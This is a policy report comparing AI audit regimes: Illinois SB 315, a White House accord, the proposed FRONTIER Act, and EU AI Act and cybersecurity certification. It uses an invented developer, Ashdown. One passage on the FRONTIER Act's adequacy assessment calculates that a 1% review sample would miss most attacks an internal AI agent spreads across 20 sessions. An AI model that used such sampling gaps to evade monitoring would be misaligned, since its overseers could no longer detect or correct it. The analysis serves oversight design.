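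However, the accord does not require the evaluator to do so. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree a scope that omits the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would benefit her business, but other accounts support her reading. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it specifies no single testing method.

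The signatories may fill some of these gaps, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord cannot work as a higher, voluntary tier until someone writes criteria, because it sets no requirement stricter than the Illinois minimum and provides no certificate that a customer could compare with another.

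The accord shows what leading developers will accept. They committed to outside audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence. They said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have separately pushed for government guardrails, NDTV Profit reports, whereas Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wants the industry to regulate itself. A company that has signed can hardly argue that outside audits are unworkable, but it can still oppose a standard written by the government, a licensing system for auditors or a duty to publish their reports.

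### Compliance and adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create both kinds of assessment and give each its own rules. Its compliance audit copies much of the wording of SB 315, but the federal auditor would check only the framework, not the transparency reports, and would have a clear right to question staff and examine systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write lenient ones.

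Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would cover a slightly different group of companies from the Illinois law. A start-up that trained a frontier model, earned $200 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI development would need the federal compliance audit but not the Illinois one. A developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million over three years would need only the Illinois audit. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so the bill would still not cover a company that built dangerous models with less computing power.

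The adequacy assessment addresses a different question, and the same evidence can lead to opposite conclusions. In its framework, Ashdown promises that staff will review a random 1% of its internal AI agents' sessions within seven days. The compliance auditor checks 200 sessions selected for review, finds that staff reviewed 196 on time, and reports substantial compliance.

The IVO then considers which attacks a 1% sample of sessions could catch. If an agent spreads an attack over 20 sessions, the probability that at least one session enters the sample is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Ashdown could therefore keep its promise and still miss more than four in five such attacks. The IVO might recommend sampling 10% of sessions, which would raise the probability to about 88%.

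The IVO's benchmark, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", is less demanding than it sounds. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a literal reading, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion a year could pass despite a 10% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. It could pass even if Ashdown had neglected a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill as drafted leaves plenty of room for a voluntary scheme to assess whether a developer has reduced risk as far as it reasonably can.

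To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications for approval. Ashdown would have to give the IVO access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems on request. In a compliance audit, Ashdown could ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on Ashdown's premises, but it could restrict an IVO only through reasonable measures "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limitation in its report.

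Each assessment report would go to the Under Secretary and Ashdown at the same time, which leaves Ashdown less opportunity to negotiate the wording. Ashdown would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO another seven to judge whether they were adequate. By day 30 Ashdown would have to report the outcome to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the assessment. If the IVO concluded that a new capability or a change to a model undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to issue a supplemental report within seven days. This partly addresses how quickly audit findings go out of date.

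If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use, and a company that violated the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. Developers have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents.

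The ordinary penalties could also be large. Ashdown could owe $90 million just for refusing an IVO access for 90 days. But these penalties apply to violations such as refusing access, failing to hire an IVO or failing to respond to its report. An unfavourable assessment is not itself a violation, and the bill does not directly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory.

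### Whether one firm could do both jobs

As a very large developer, Ashdown would owe both federal assessments, because each tier of the bill adds to the duties of the tier below. The bill does not prohibit it from hiring the same firm for both. The ban on financial interests does not by itself rule this out, because the same provision allows Ashdown to pay its auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The bill also involves IVOs in compliance work, since Ashdown's report to the Under Secretary after each assessment must include the IVO's determination on whether Ashdown conforms to its framework.

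The Under Secretary could still prohibit the combination through the licensing rules, which must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of revenue. A prohibition is worth considering because an IVO might recommend the 10% sampling rule and, after Ashdown added it to the framework, return as compliance auditor to check a control it had designed.

A dual role could make staff less open as well. Ordinarily, a compliance auditor gives its report to the developer, which publishes a redacted version within 30 days. A firm that was also Ashdown's IVO could not easily ignore signs of imminent danger found during the compliance audit, and would probably have to refer them to the Secretary. This would be good for safety, but Ashdown's lawyers might respond by limiting what staff tell the auditor.

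Sharing the evidence between two firms is safer. Ashdown has to keep an unredacted copy of each compliance report, and the IVO could request it as information reasonably necessary for its own work. The IVO could then accept the factual findings it trusted, recheck a few of them and spend most of its time on adequacy.

### What one engagement could supply

The crosswalk below shows how far the same evidence would go. It treats the two compliance audits together because their questions are so similar.

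| Evidence collected once | Compliance audits (Illinois and federal) | White House accord | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and its revision history | Has Ashdown published and followed it? | What does Ashdown intend its controls to do? | Would following it reduce risk enough? |
| Records of tests before release | Did Ashdown run the tests it promised? | Do the tests work as designed? | Could a dangerous capability escape them? |
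| Logs of internal agents | Did staff review what they promised to review? | Does the monitor flag staged misbehaviour? | Would monitoring catch a serious attack in time? |
| Security tests on model weights | Are the promised protections in place? | Do they detect and stop intruders as intended? | Are they strong enough for the likely attackers? |
| Interviews and board papers | Do the responsible staff have real authority? | Do findings reach the board committee, and does the company fix them? | Are governance policies and practices adequate? |
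| Incident records | Did staff follow the response plan? | Did detection work? | Do past incidents reveal a risk that the framework misses? |

Some of the work serves only one of the audits. Illinois requires a check on transparency reports and internal-risk summaries, which the federal compliance audit leaves out. Only the adequacy assessment requires an estimate of a model's benefits. It is also likely to need the hardest tests, because an assessor judging whether a safeguard is strong enough has to try seriously to defeat it. Ashdown should design a shared test to meet the needs of the adequacy assessment and take the compliance findings from it, because a test designed only to confirm that a promise was kept would seldom be deep enough for the IVO.

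SB 315 and the bill would require at least four reports a year on Ashdown: one for Illinois, one for the federal compliance audit and two from the IVO. Two visits could provide the evidence for all four if the auditors collected the compliance evidence during one of the IVO's half-yearly reviews. The accord's assessment could draw on either visit. Access would have to follow the IVO's terms, because an auditor barred from taking notes would have little to pass on.

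### What would happen to state audits

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged, the Illinois audit might disappear. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the clause's targets, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

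The word "new" makes the effect less certain. If it refers only to obligations that states create after the federal law, Illinois could keep its audit. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, Illinois could enforce only the parts of its audit requirement that match them. The ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. That wording and the sponsors' summary suggest that the sponsors meant to include existing statutes. The courts would probably have to decide.

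SB 315 avoids duplication by letting developers comply through federal requirements. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. A developer that declares that it intends to follow a designated federal law counts as complying with SB 315 to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If it fails to meet them, it violates the Illinois law. This form of evidence reuse is much simpler than California's because nobody has to compare individual findings.

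The FRONTIER Act might not qualify, however. A qualifying federal law must require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, but the bill's compliance audit covers only the framework. The accord is even less likely to qualify, since its four layers include no duty to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

State rules on auditors would be more likely to survive preemption than state audit mandates, because the preemption clause protects only developers. California's registration and designation schemes would probably remain in force, but the mandate that Newsom's administration recommended in November would probably be preempted. The bill also preserves state laws on AI that governments buy for their own use, so a state could still require its suppliers to hold a higher-tier certificate even if it could no longer require every developer to undergo an audit.

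### Licensed auditors or government reviewers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a sponsor of the bill, said that it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models and gives companies clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state requirements. The crosswalk only partly supports this argument. The compliance questions under SB 315 and the bill are so similar that having both would add little work, although the burden would grow if more states wrote their own versions. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill and wants to keep refining it with the sponsors.

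*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The point about records is a good one, because the bill does not specify what a developer must record while it trains and tests a model. It only makes developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. An auditor who arrives months later may find no record of a crucial decision.

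One response would be to have government staff carry out the assessments. They would have no client to lose, whereas a developer chooses its IVO and can replace it. They could use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which most private firms cannot see. They could also pass an urgent finding directly to the official with the power to act on it.

The main weaknesses of this approach are limited capacity and secrecy. Government would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, usually at lower pay. The federal government already has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, linked to an executive order of 2 June 2026, but has kept it confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, urged Trump in September to publish the framework. Outsiders cannot judge whether a secret review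 is rigorous or whether officials treat rival companies equally. An IVO's findings would at least appear in redacted form.

The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two models. Private firms would carry out the assessments, but the government would license them, receive their full reports and decide on emergency orders. It could revoke the licence of an IVO that had approved inadequately protected models, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. The bill does not require a different IVO to do this, but it should, because the same IVO could repeat its mistakes.

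### Status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. It grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no further action in September. The bill is very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and it will lapse if it does not.

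The FRONTIER Act's sponsors can reintroduce it, but they will face a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that their approach to AI legislation is still unclear. Democrats may be more willing than Republicans to require audits and less willing to override state laws. In that case, Ashdown could need both the federal and Illinois audits at the same time, and would have a stronger reason to combine them.

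## The EU AI Act: legal assessment and voluntary certificates from the same body

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires an assessment before a company sells certain AI systems. Companies can do most of these assessments themselves, but some need an outside body that a government has designated. Several firms preparing for this work also sell voluntary AI certificates, so one firm may soon be able to do both jobs for the same client. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

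### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act requires a conformity assessment, meaning a check against its legal requirements, only for "high-risk" systems. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Some of these systems need a notified body, which an EU member state designates to carry out third-party assessments under EU product law. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the provision that assigns the procedures, and the Omnibus together produce this division:

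| Type of AI | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has applied the relevant European standards or Commission specifications in full; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, including education, employment and law enforcement | The provider |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
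| Safety components of vehicles, aircraft and (since July 2026) machinery | Nobody under the AI Act itself, because the product laws will add their own AI rules |
| General-purpose models | Nobody, because separate rules apply |

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. If the police or immigration authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

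The number of biometric systems that need a notified body depends on harmonised standards. These are European standards that create a presumption of conformity once the EU has published references to them. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reported that the standards for the AI Act were still pending. If neither standards nor Commission specifications are ready by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

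Ashdown, the invented developer, also sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act requires Ashdown to assess this tool itself and gives a notified body no role, even at Ashdown's request. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, as reproduced on SpringLex, a website of EU legislation, lists three checks. Ashdown verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the tool's technical documentation, and confirms that the tool's design process and later monitoring match that documentation.

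A voluntary certificate would therefore be the only outside assessment of the recruitment tool. Ashdown could use the certifier's findings in its own legal assessment, but would remain responsible for the conclusion. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep these uses under self-assessment for years.

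### Frontier models and the code of practice

Ashdown's frontier model is a general-purpose model, so it needs no conformity assessment. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties.

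Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as evaluating it themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. A developer can also skip it after looking for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finding nobody suitable, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories should give outside evaluators free access to the model so they can look for risks the earlier tests missed.

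There are few evaluators, so the exception for developers that cannot find one is understandable, but it means the code does not guarantee an outside evaluation. The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Under the Omnibus, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. An evaluator's report under the code is therefore evidence rather than a certificate. Ashdown could also offer the same report to a private certifier.

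Ashdown could still need a notified body if it built a high-risk product on its model, such as a tool that infers customers' emotions from their voices. Because Ashdown would have developed both the model and the tool, the AI Office would be responsible under the Omnibus for any third-party assessment. Ashdown would apply to the Commission, which would entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf.

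Providers can normally choose any notified body, but the Omnibus does not specify whether Ashdown could choose in this case. If the Commission chose, Ashdown could combine the assessment with a voluntary one only if the Commission happened to pick a suitable firm. But Ashdown could less easily reward a lenient assessor with repeat business, although it would still pay the notified body directly.

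### What the notified body examines

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses Ashdown's quality management system, the set of procedures Ashdown uses to design, test and monitor its AI systems. It also examines the emotion tool's technical documentation. If the tool meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate".

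The notified body's access increases in stages:

1. It reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data that Ashdown used for training, validation and testing.
2. It can ask Ashdown for more evidence or further tests. If Ashdown's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, only when every other reasonable method has proved insufficient. It has to give reasons for the request.

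A voluntary scheme could demand access to the model from the first day, because nobody has to apply for its certificate. In a shared audit, the team might therefore find a weakness it would have missed under the Act's staged procedure. Ashdown's lawyers may try to keep such findings out of the legal file, but a notified body that knows about a serious fault can hardly certify the tool. Ashdown and the assessor should agree in the contract, before the visit, how to handle such findings.

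A notified body's staff have a duty of professional secrecy over everything they learn in a legal assessment, except towards the authorities that oversee them. So they would probably need Ashdown's permission to copy a finding into the voluntary file, even if the same people worked on both.

After issuing the certificate, the notified body audits Ashdown periodically and may retest the tool. Ashdown must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning, changes that Ashdown specified in advance do not count as substantial. A legal certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, whereas management-system certificates normally last three, with yearly checks. One firm could still combine the yearly visits, but the two certificates would usually need renewing at different times.

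### Whether a notified body can sell both

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be a legal entity established in a member state, with enough permanent staff who understand the relevant AI systems and data. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The body must keep information confidential, and it must carry liability insurance unless the member state takes on the liability.

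This list does not prohibit a notified body from selling voluntary certificates. It bars activities that might conflict with the body's independence, "in particular" consultancy. A voluntary assessment of a product against published criteria is not consultancy in the ordinary sense, because the assessor reports a conclusion and leaves the client to work out how to fix any problems.

Services that come before an assessment are difficult to classify. An assessor that tells Ashdown its emotion tool performs worse for speakers with some accents is reporting a finding. But if the assessor then recommends a new dataset and helps Ashdown build it, the assessor has started to develop the tool and cannot credibly assess the result. Many firms sell "gap analyses" and "readiness assessments", which can be either kind of work depending on how much advice they include. A firm that intends to become a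 notified body should limit these services to listing what is missing.

Selling several certificates to one client worsens an assessor's conflict of interest, but Article 31 does not cap the share of income a notified body can earn from one client. The Act relies instead on general duties of impartiality and on oversight by the authority that designated the body. Capping that share, or requiring the body to disclose it, would address the problem more directly.

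### Keeping the CE marking separate

A company that sells both kinds of certificate must also stop customers from confusing them. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements carries the CE marking, which manufacturers use to declare that a product complies with EU law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) makes this the only marking that can attest to compliance with the EU laws that require it. The regulation prohibits markings that are likely to mislead people about the CE marking's meaning or form, but allows any others that leave the CE marking visible, legible and unchanged in meaning.

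*The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) explains that an additional mark must serve a different function from the CE marking. The guide is not legally binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, calls it key to interpreting EU product rules.

These rules affect the wording of a higher-tier certificate. A mark reading "AI Act compliant" would convey the same thing as the CE marking and is probably unlawful. "Exceeds the AI Act" is also risky, because it implies compliance. A mark that names its own criteria, such as a maximum error rate in a published test, serves a different purpose from the CE marking. A voluntary scheme in the EU should therefore state what it tested and let buyers compare that with the law.

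Certifiers have confused legal assessment with voluntary certification before. *Note on voluntary certificates* describes how some of them issued voluntary certificates for products covered by EU law, especially during the COVID-19 crisis. The practice later spread to very dangerous products, including civil explosives, for which the law always requires a notified body. Certifiers' websites usually presented the certificates as a kind of quality mark. But some certificates displayed the number of a notified body that had no designation for those products, and very often they displayed the CE marking too. The note concludes that this is incompatible with EU product law because it causes confusion.

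AI buyers could easily make the same mistake. Ashdown's recruitment tool will carry a CE marking based on Ashdown's own assessment. If Ashdown also displays a voluntary certificate from a well-known notified body, an employer may assume that the body checked the tool's legal compliance. The certificate should leave out the notified body number and the CE marking, name the voluntary scheme, and state that it has no effect under the Act.

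### BSI and DEKRA

The British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards and certification company, announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes how the schemes fit alongside BSI's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

| Service | What BSI assesses | Criteria | Result | Effect under the AI Act |
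|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometrics (pilot) | Documentation, quality management system and, where applicable, the model and data | The Act's notified-body procedure | Legal certificate and attestation of the quality system, once BSI has been designated | None before designation |
| Language-model applications | A finished application, such as a chatbot | Measures such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity | Independent evaluation | None |
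| Product risk management | A specific product, model or module | NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a risk-management standard | Certificate, technical report and BSI Mark of Trust | None |
| Existing management-system certification | How an organisation runs its AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate | None by itself |

BSI has not yet become a notified body for the AI Act, so the biometric scheme only helps companies prepare. A British company cannot itself be a notified body, because the Act requires notified bodies to be established in a member state. BSI would need to use an EU subsidiary, and its Dutch one is already a notified body for medical devices.

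Suppose Ashdown enters its emotion tool in the pilot in March 2027 and BSI's subsidiary obtains designation in January 2028. To issue a legal certificate, the subsidiary must accept a formal application and make a new decision rather than convert the pilot's conclusion, though it could reuse evidence that is still accurate, such as descriptions of how Ashdown collected its training data. It must also be sure that the pilot team did not advise Ashdown on how to pass.

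BSI's services overlap less than they appear to, because the risk-management scheme is for products that do not need a mandatory third-party assessment. Ashdown would use the biometric scheme for the emotion tool and the risk-management scheme for the recruitment tool. Most of the sharing would be between products. If both teams needed to know how Ashdown handles complaints and approves new releases, BSI could establish this once and use it in both files, but each team would still have to examine its own product.

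None of the voluntary services is a higher tier in the strict sense either. NIST's framework helps organisations manage risk but does not set a level of safety above the legal minimum. An employer could learn more about the recruitment tool from the risk-management certificate than from Ashdown's own declaration, mainly because an outsider did the checking.

BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. This suggests some demand for voluntary certificates, but BSI sells such certificates, and people who say they would trust a certified product may not pay extra for it.

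DEKRA, a German testing company, has gone further than BSI. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess all three types of high-risk biometric system. The announcement describes DEKRA as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", but accreditation is not the same as designation as a notified body. Like BSI, DEKRA had not announced by October that it was a notified body.

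A national authority still has to notify the Commission and the other member states of each body it approves, according to *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. The body can start work if nobody objects within two weeks, or within two months if its application relies on evidence other than an accreditation certificate. DEKRA's accreditation should therefore speed up its designation and reassure customers in the meantime, but DEKRA cannot yet issue the legal certificate.

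### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contributes

Many companies will already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when they begin complying with the Act. The standard overlaps with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose the scope of its management system, set its own objectives and omit controls it can justify not needing. An organisation can therefore satisfy the standard without meeting the Act's requirements. By contrast, *prEN 18286*, a draft European standard written for Article 17, defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers.

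The table maps the main parts of Article 17 to the evidence that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is likely to produce.

| Duty under Article 17 | Evidence that can carry over | What Ashdown still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Policies, lists of legal obligations and change procedures | How it classified each system, which assessment route applies and which changes need a new assessment |
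| Design, development and testing | Life-cycle procedures, approvals and test plans | That the emotion tool itself is accurate, robust and secure enough |
| Data management | Records of where data came from and how staff check its quality | That this tool's data meets the Act's standards, including on bias |
| Risk management | Risk and impact assessments | That they cover health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life |
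| Monitoring after sale | Procedures for watching systems in use | A monitoring plan that meets the Act's requirements |
| Serious incidents | Internal reporting and response procedures | That it can report to the right authority within the legal deadlines |
| Responsibilities, resources and records | Job descriptions, training records and document controls | That named staff are accountable for each legal duty and that it keeps documents for ten years |

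The evidence in the last row carries over best because it concerns the whole organisation. The evidence on testing and data is weaker. In a management-system audit, the auditor usually checks procedures against a sample of records. If Ashdown has 12 AI products and the auditor picks three at random, the emotion tool has a 25% chance of being included. A notified body could accept the audit as evidence that Ashdown has a sound testing procedure, but not that staff followed it for this tool.

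The first row matters most for compliance. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, starts its advice on building a quality system with regulatory compliance, conformity assessment and change management. A general management standard cannot cover these in detail because it has to work in countries with very different laws.

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so its certificate creates no presumption of conformity. prEN 18286 could create one for the Article 17 duty once it is completed and its reference is published. A company starting from nothing should probably build its system around prEN 18286 and, for customers outside the EU, add whatever else ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A company that already holds the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep its procedures and fill the gaps listed in the right-hand column.

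The two audits also require the auditor to hold different accreditations. Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditing AI management systems, such as suitable expertise. For the Act's notified-body procedure, Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a body with only the management-system accreditation has not shown that it can assess the technology. A firm that wants to combine the audits needs both accreditations, or a partner that holds the one it lacks.

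Another draft standard, prEN 18285, could make evidence easier to share. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, says the standard sets out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each of the Act's requirements. If voluntary certifiers labelled their findings the same way, a notified body could quickly see which were relevant. EU cybersecurity certificates can also count as proof of compliance with some of the Act's security requirements.

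### Procedures borrowed from product law

For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the Act uses the assessment procedure in the law that already covers the product. This avoids assessing the same product twice. It is the closest thing in the Act to a shared audit, although it combines assessments under two laws rather than under a law and a voluntary scheme. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, argue that these procedures often do not suit AI.

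They mapped every available procedure in the product laws and found wide variation. In a "type examination", for example, a notified body examines a product's design. The manufacturer can often combine this with a check on finished products, so that nobody audits its quality management system. This may be adequate for a metal valve, which stays the same after it leaves the factory. But if a gas boiler uses AI to decide when to shut off the gas supply, its safety depends on how the manufacturer monitors and updates the AI, and a single examination of the design cannot establish that.

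The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have added an assessment of the quality management system to the borrowed procedures but deleted the reference to the Act's technical checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, because under a procedure based entirely on quality assurance, a notified body could approve the boiler manufacturer's organisation without examining or testing the AI.

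The final Omnibus fixes both problems. It requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the technical checks and adds surveillance after approval. The article went to press before the final text appeared in the Official Journal, so its criticism on this point is out of date. The Act's other blind spots remain:

- A product's AI counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, and their authors did not consider whether AI could make a low-risk product more dangerous.
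- Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even when the device belongs to a high-risk class. Their AI therefore escapes the Act's high-risk requirements altogether. Jacobs and colleagues think that legislators probably did not intend this.
- For recruitment, education and most other listed uses, the provider checks its own quality system before sale, with no later surveillance by an outsider.

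Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues also asked whether the Act treats AI in these products as high-risk. Read literally, it might not, because the outside assessment is optional. They argued that the AI should count as high-risk anyway, since the Act's conditions for using this option would otherwise be pointless. The Omnibus supports their reading. Under the Omnibus, classifying a product as high-risk does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure, but the manufacturer can avoid a notified body only if it also applies standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

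The gap for custom-made devices is the most promising of these for a voluntary scheme. A hospital could require the manufacturer of a custom diagnostic program to obtain an outside assessment against the Act's high-risk requirements, even though the law does not require one. The certificate would add a check missing from the law, as long as it did not suggest that the program had passed a legal assessment.

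### One application for several designations

The Omnibus also reduces duplicate work for assessors. A firm that assesses both medical devices and the AI inside them needs designation under the medical-device law and the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Omnibus, would have let such a firm submit one application for both designations. The final text allows this only where the product law also provides for a single application.

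Other changes help firms even without the single-application procedure. A firm with designations under more than one product law has to apply only once under the AI Act, and its AI designation then covers all of those laws. It can also use documents from its existing designations to "support and expedite" the new one. The original Act, as SpringLex reproduces it, said only that such documents could support the new designation. These changes do not help a firm that wants to assess only biometric systems, because no other product law is involved.

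A notified body that already works under one of the product laws can assess the AI in those products before it is designated under the AI Act, if its earlier approval included checks of its independence and competence that match the relevant parts of Article 31. It must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

Each designation has a limited scope, which the Omnibus describes with a list of codes. One group of codes covers the product or biometric use and another covers the technology. For Ashdown's emotion tool, the notified body would probably need the codes for emotion recognition and for systems based on general-purpose models. A body that had only assessed simpler voice software might lack the second. The owner of a voluntary scheme could also use the codes, admitting any notified body that has the right ones and checking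 only the extra skills that the scheme's own criteria require, such as experience of trying to defeat a model's safeguards.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's risk and quality systems into those that product laws already require. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that providers can skip the duplicate requirement. It must also ask Europe's standards organisations for standards that help companies comply with both sets of laws together.

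Systems already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without a new assessment until their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly. Demand for notified bodies will therefore grow gradually, and for several years many buyers of older systems will have only voluntary certificates to rely on.

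## EU cybersecurity certificates that count as proof of legal compliance

An EU cybersecurity certificate, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, can create a presumption of conformity with some of the security requirements in EU law. This way of reusing evidence is more settled than California's because EU legislators have already accepted a whole category of certificates, although how much each certificate covers is still an open question.

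### What an evaluator does at each level

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) created the framework for these certificates. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts a scheme for a type of product, service or process, and the European Commission adopts it. Certification is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory. A scheme can offer up to three assurance levels.

| Level | Threat the evaluation addresses | Minimum work | Who normally issues the certificate |
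|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review the technical documentation | An accredited certifier |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test that security functions work correctly | An accredited certifier |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | Do the same checks, judge the security functions against the state of the art, and attempt to break in | A national authority, or a certifier acting with its approval |

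Suppose Ashdown's software locks an account after five wrong passwords. At the basic level, the evaluator might only read the design document to confirm that the lock exists. At the substantial level, the evaluator enters five wrong passwords, checks that the account locks, and searches public databases for known flaws in the software's components. At the high level, a skilled tester also tries to get around the lock, perhaps by resetting the counter or hijacking a logged-in user's session.

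Some schemes may also let a manufacturer assess a low-risk product itself at the basic level and issue a "statement of conformity" instead of a certificate.

Under the Act's definition, a certificate's level indicates how thoroughly the product was evaluated against the scheme's requirements, but does not measure how secure the product is. A simple device with a "substantial" certificate could be harder to attack than a complicated one with a "high" certificate.

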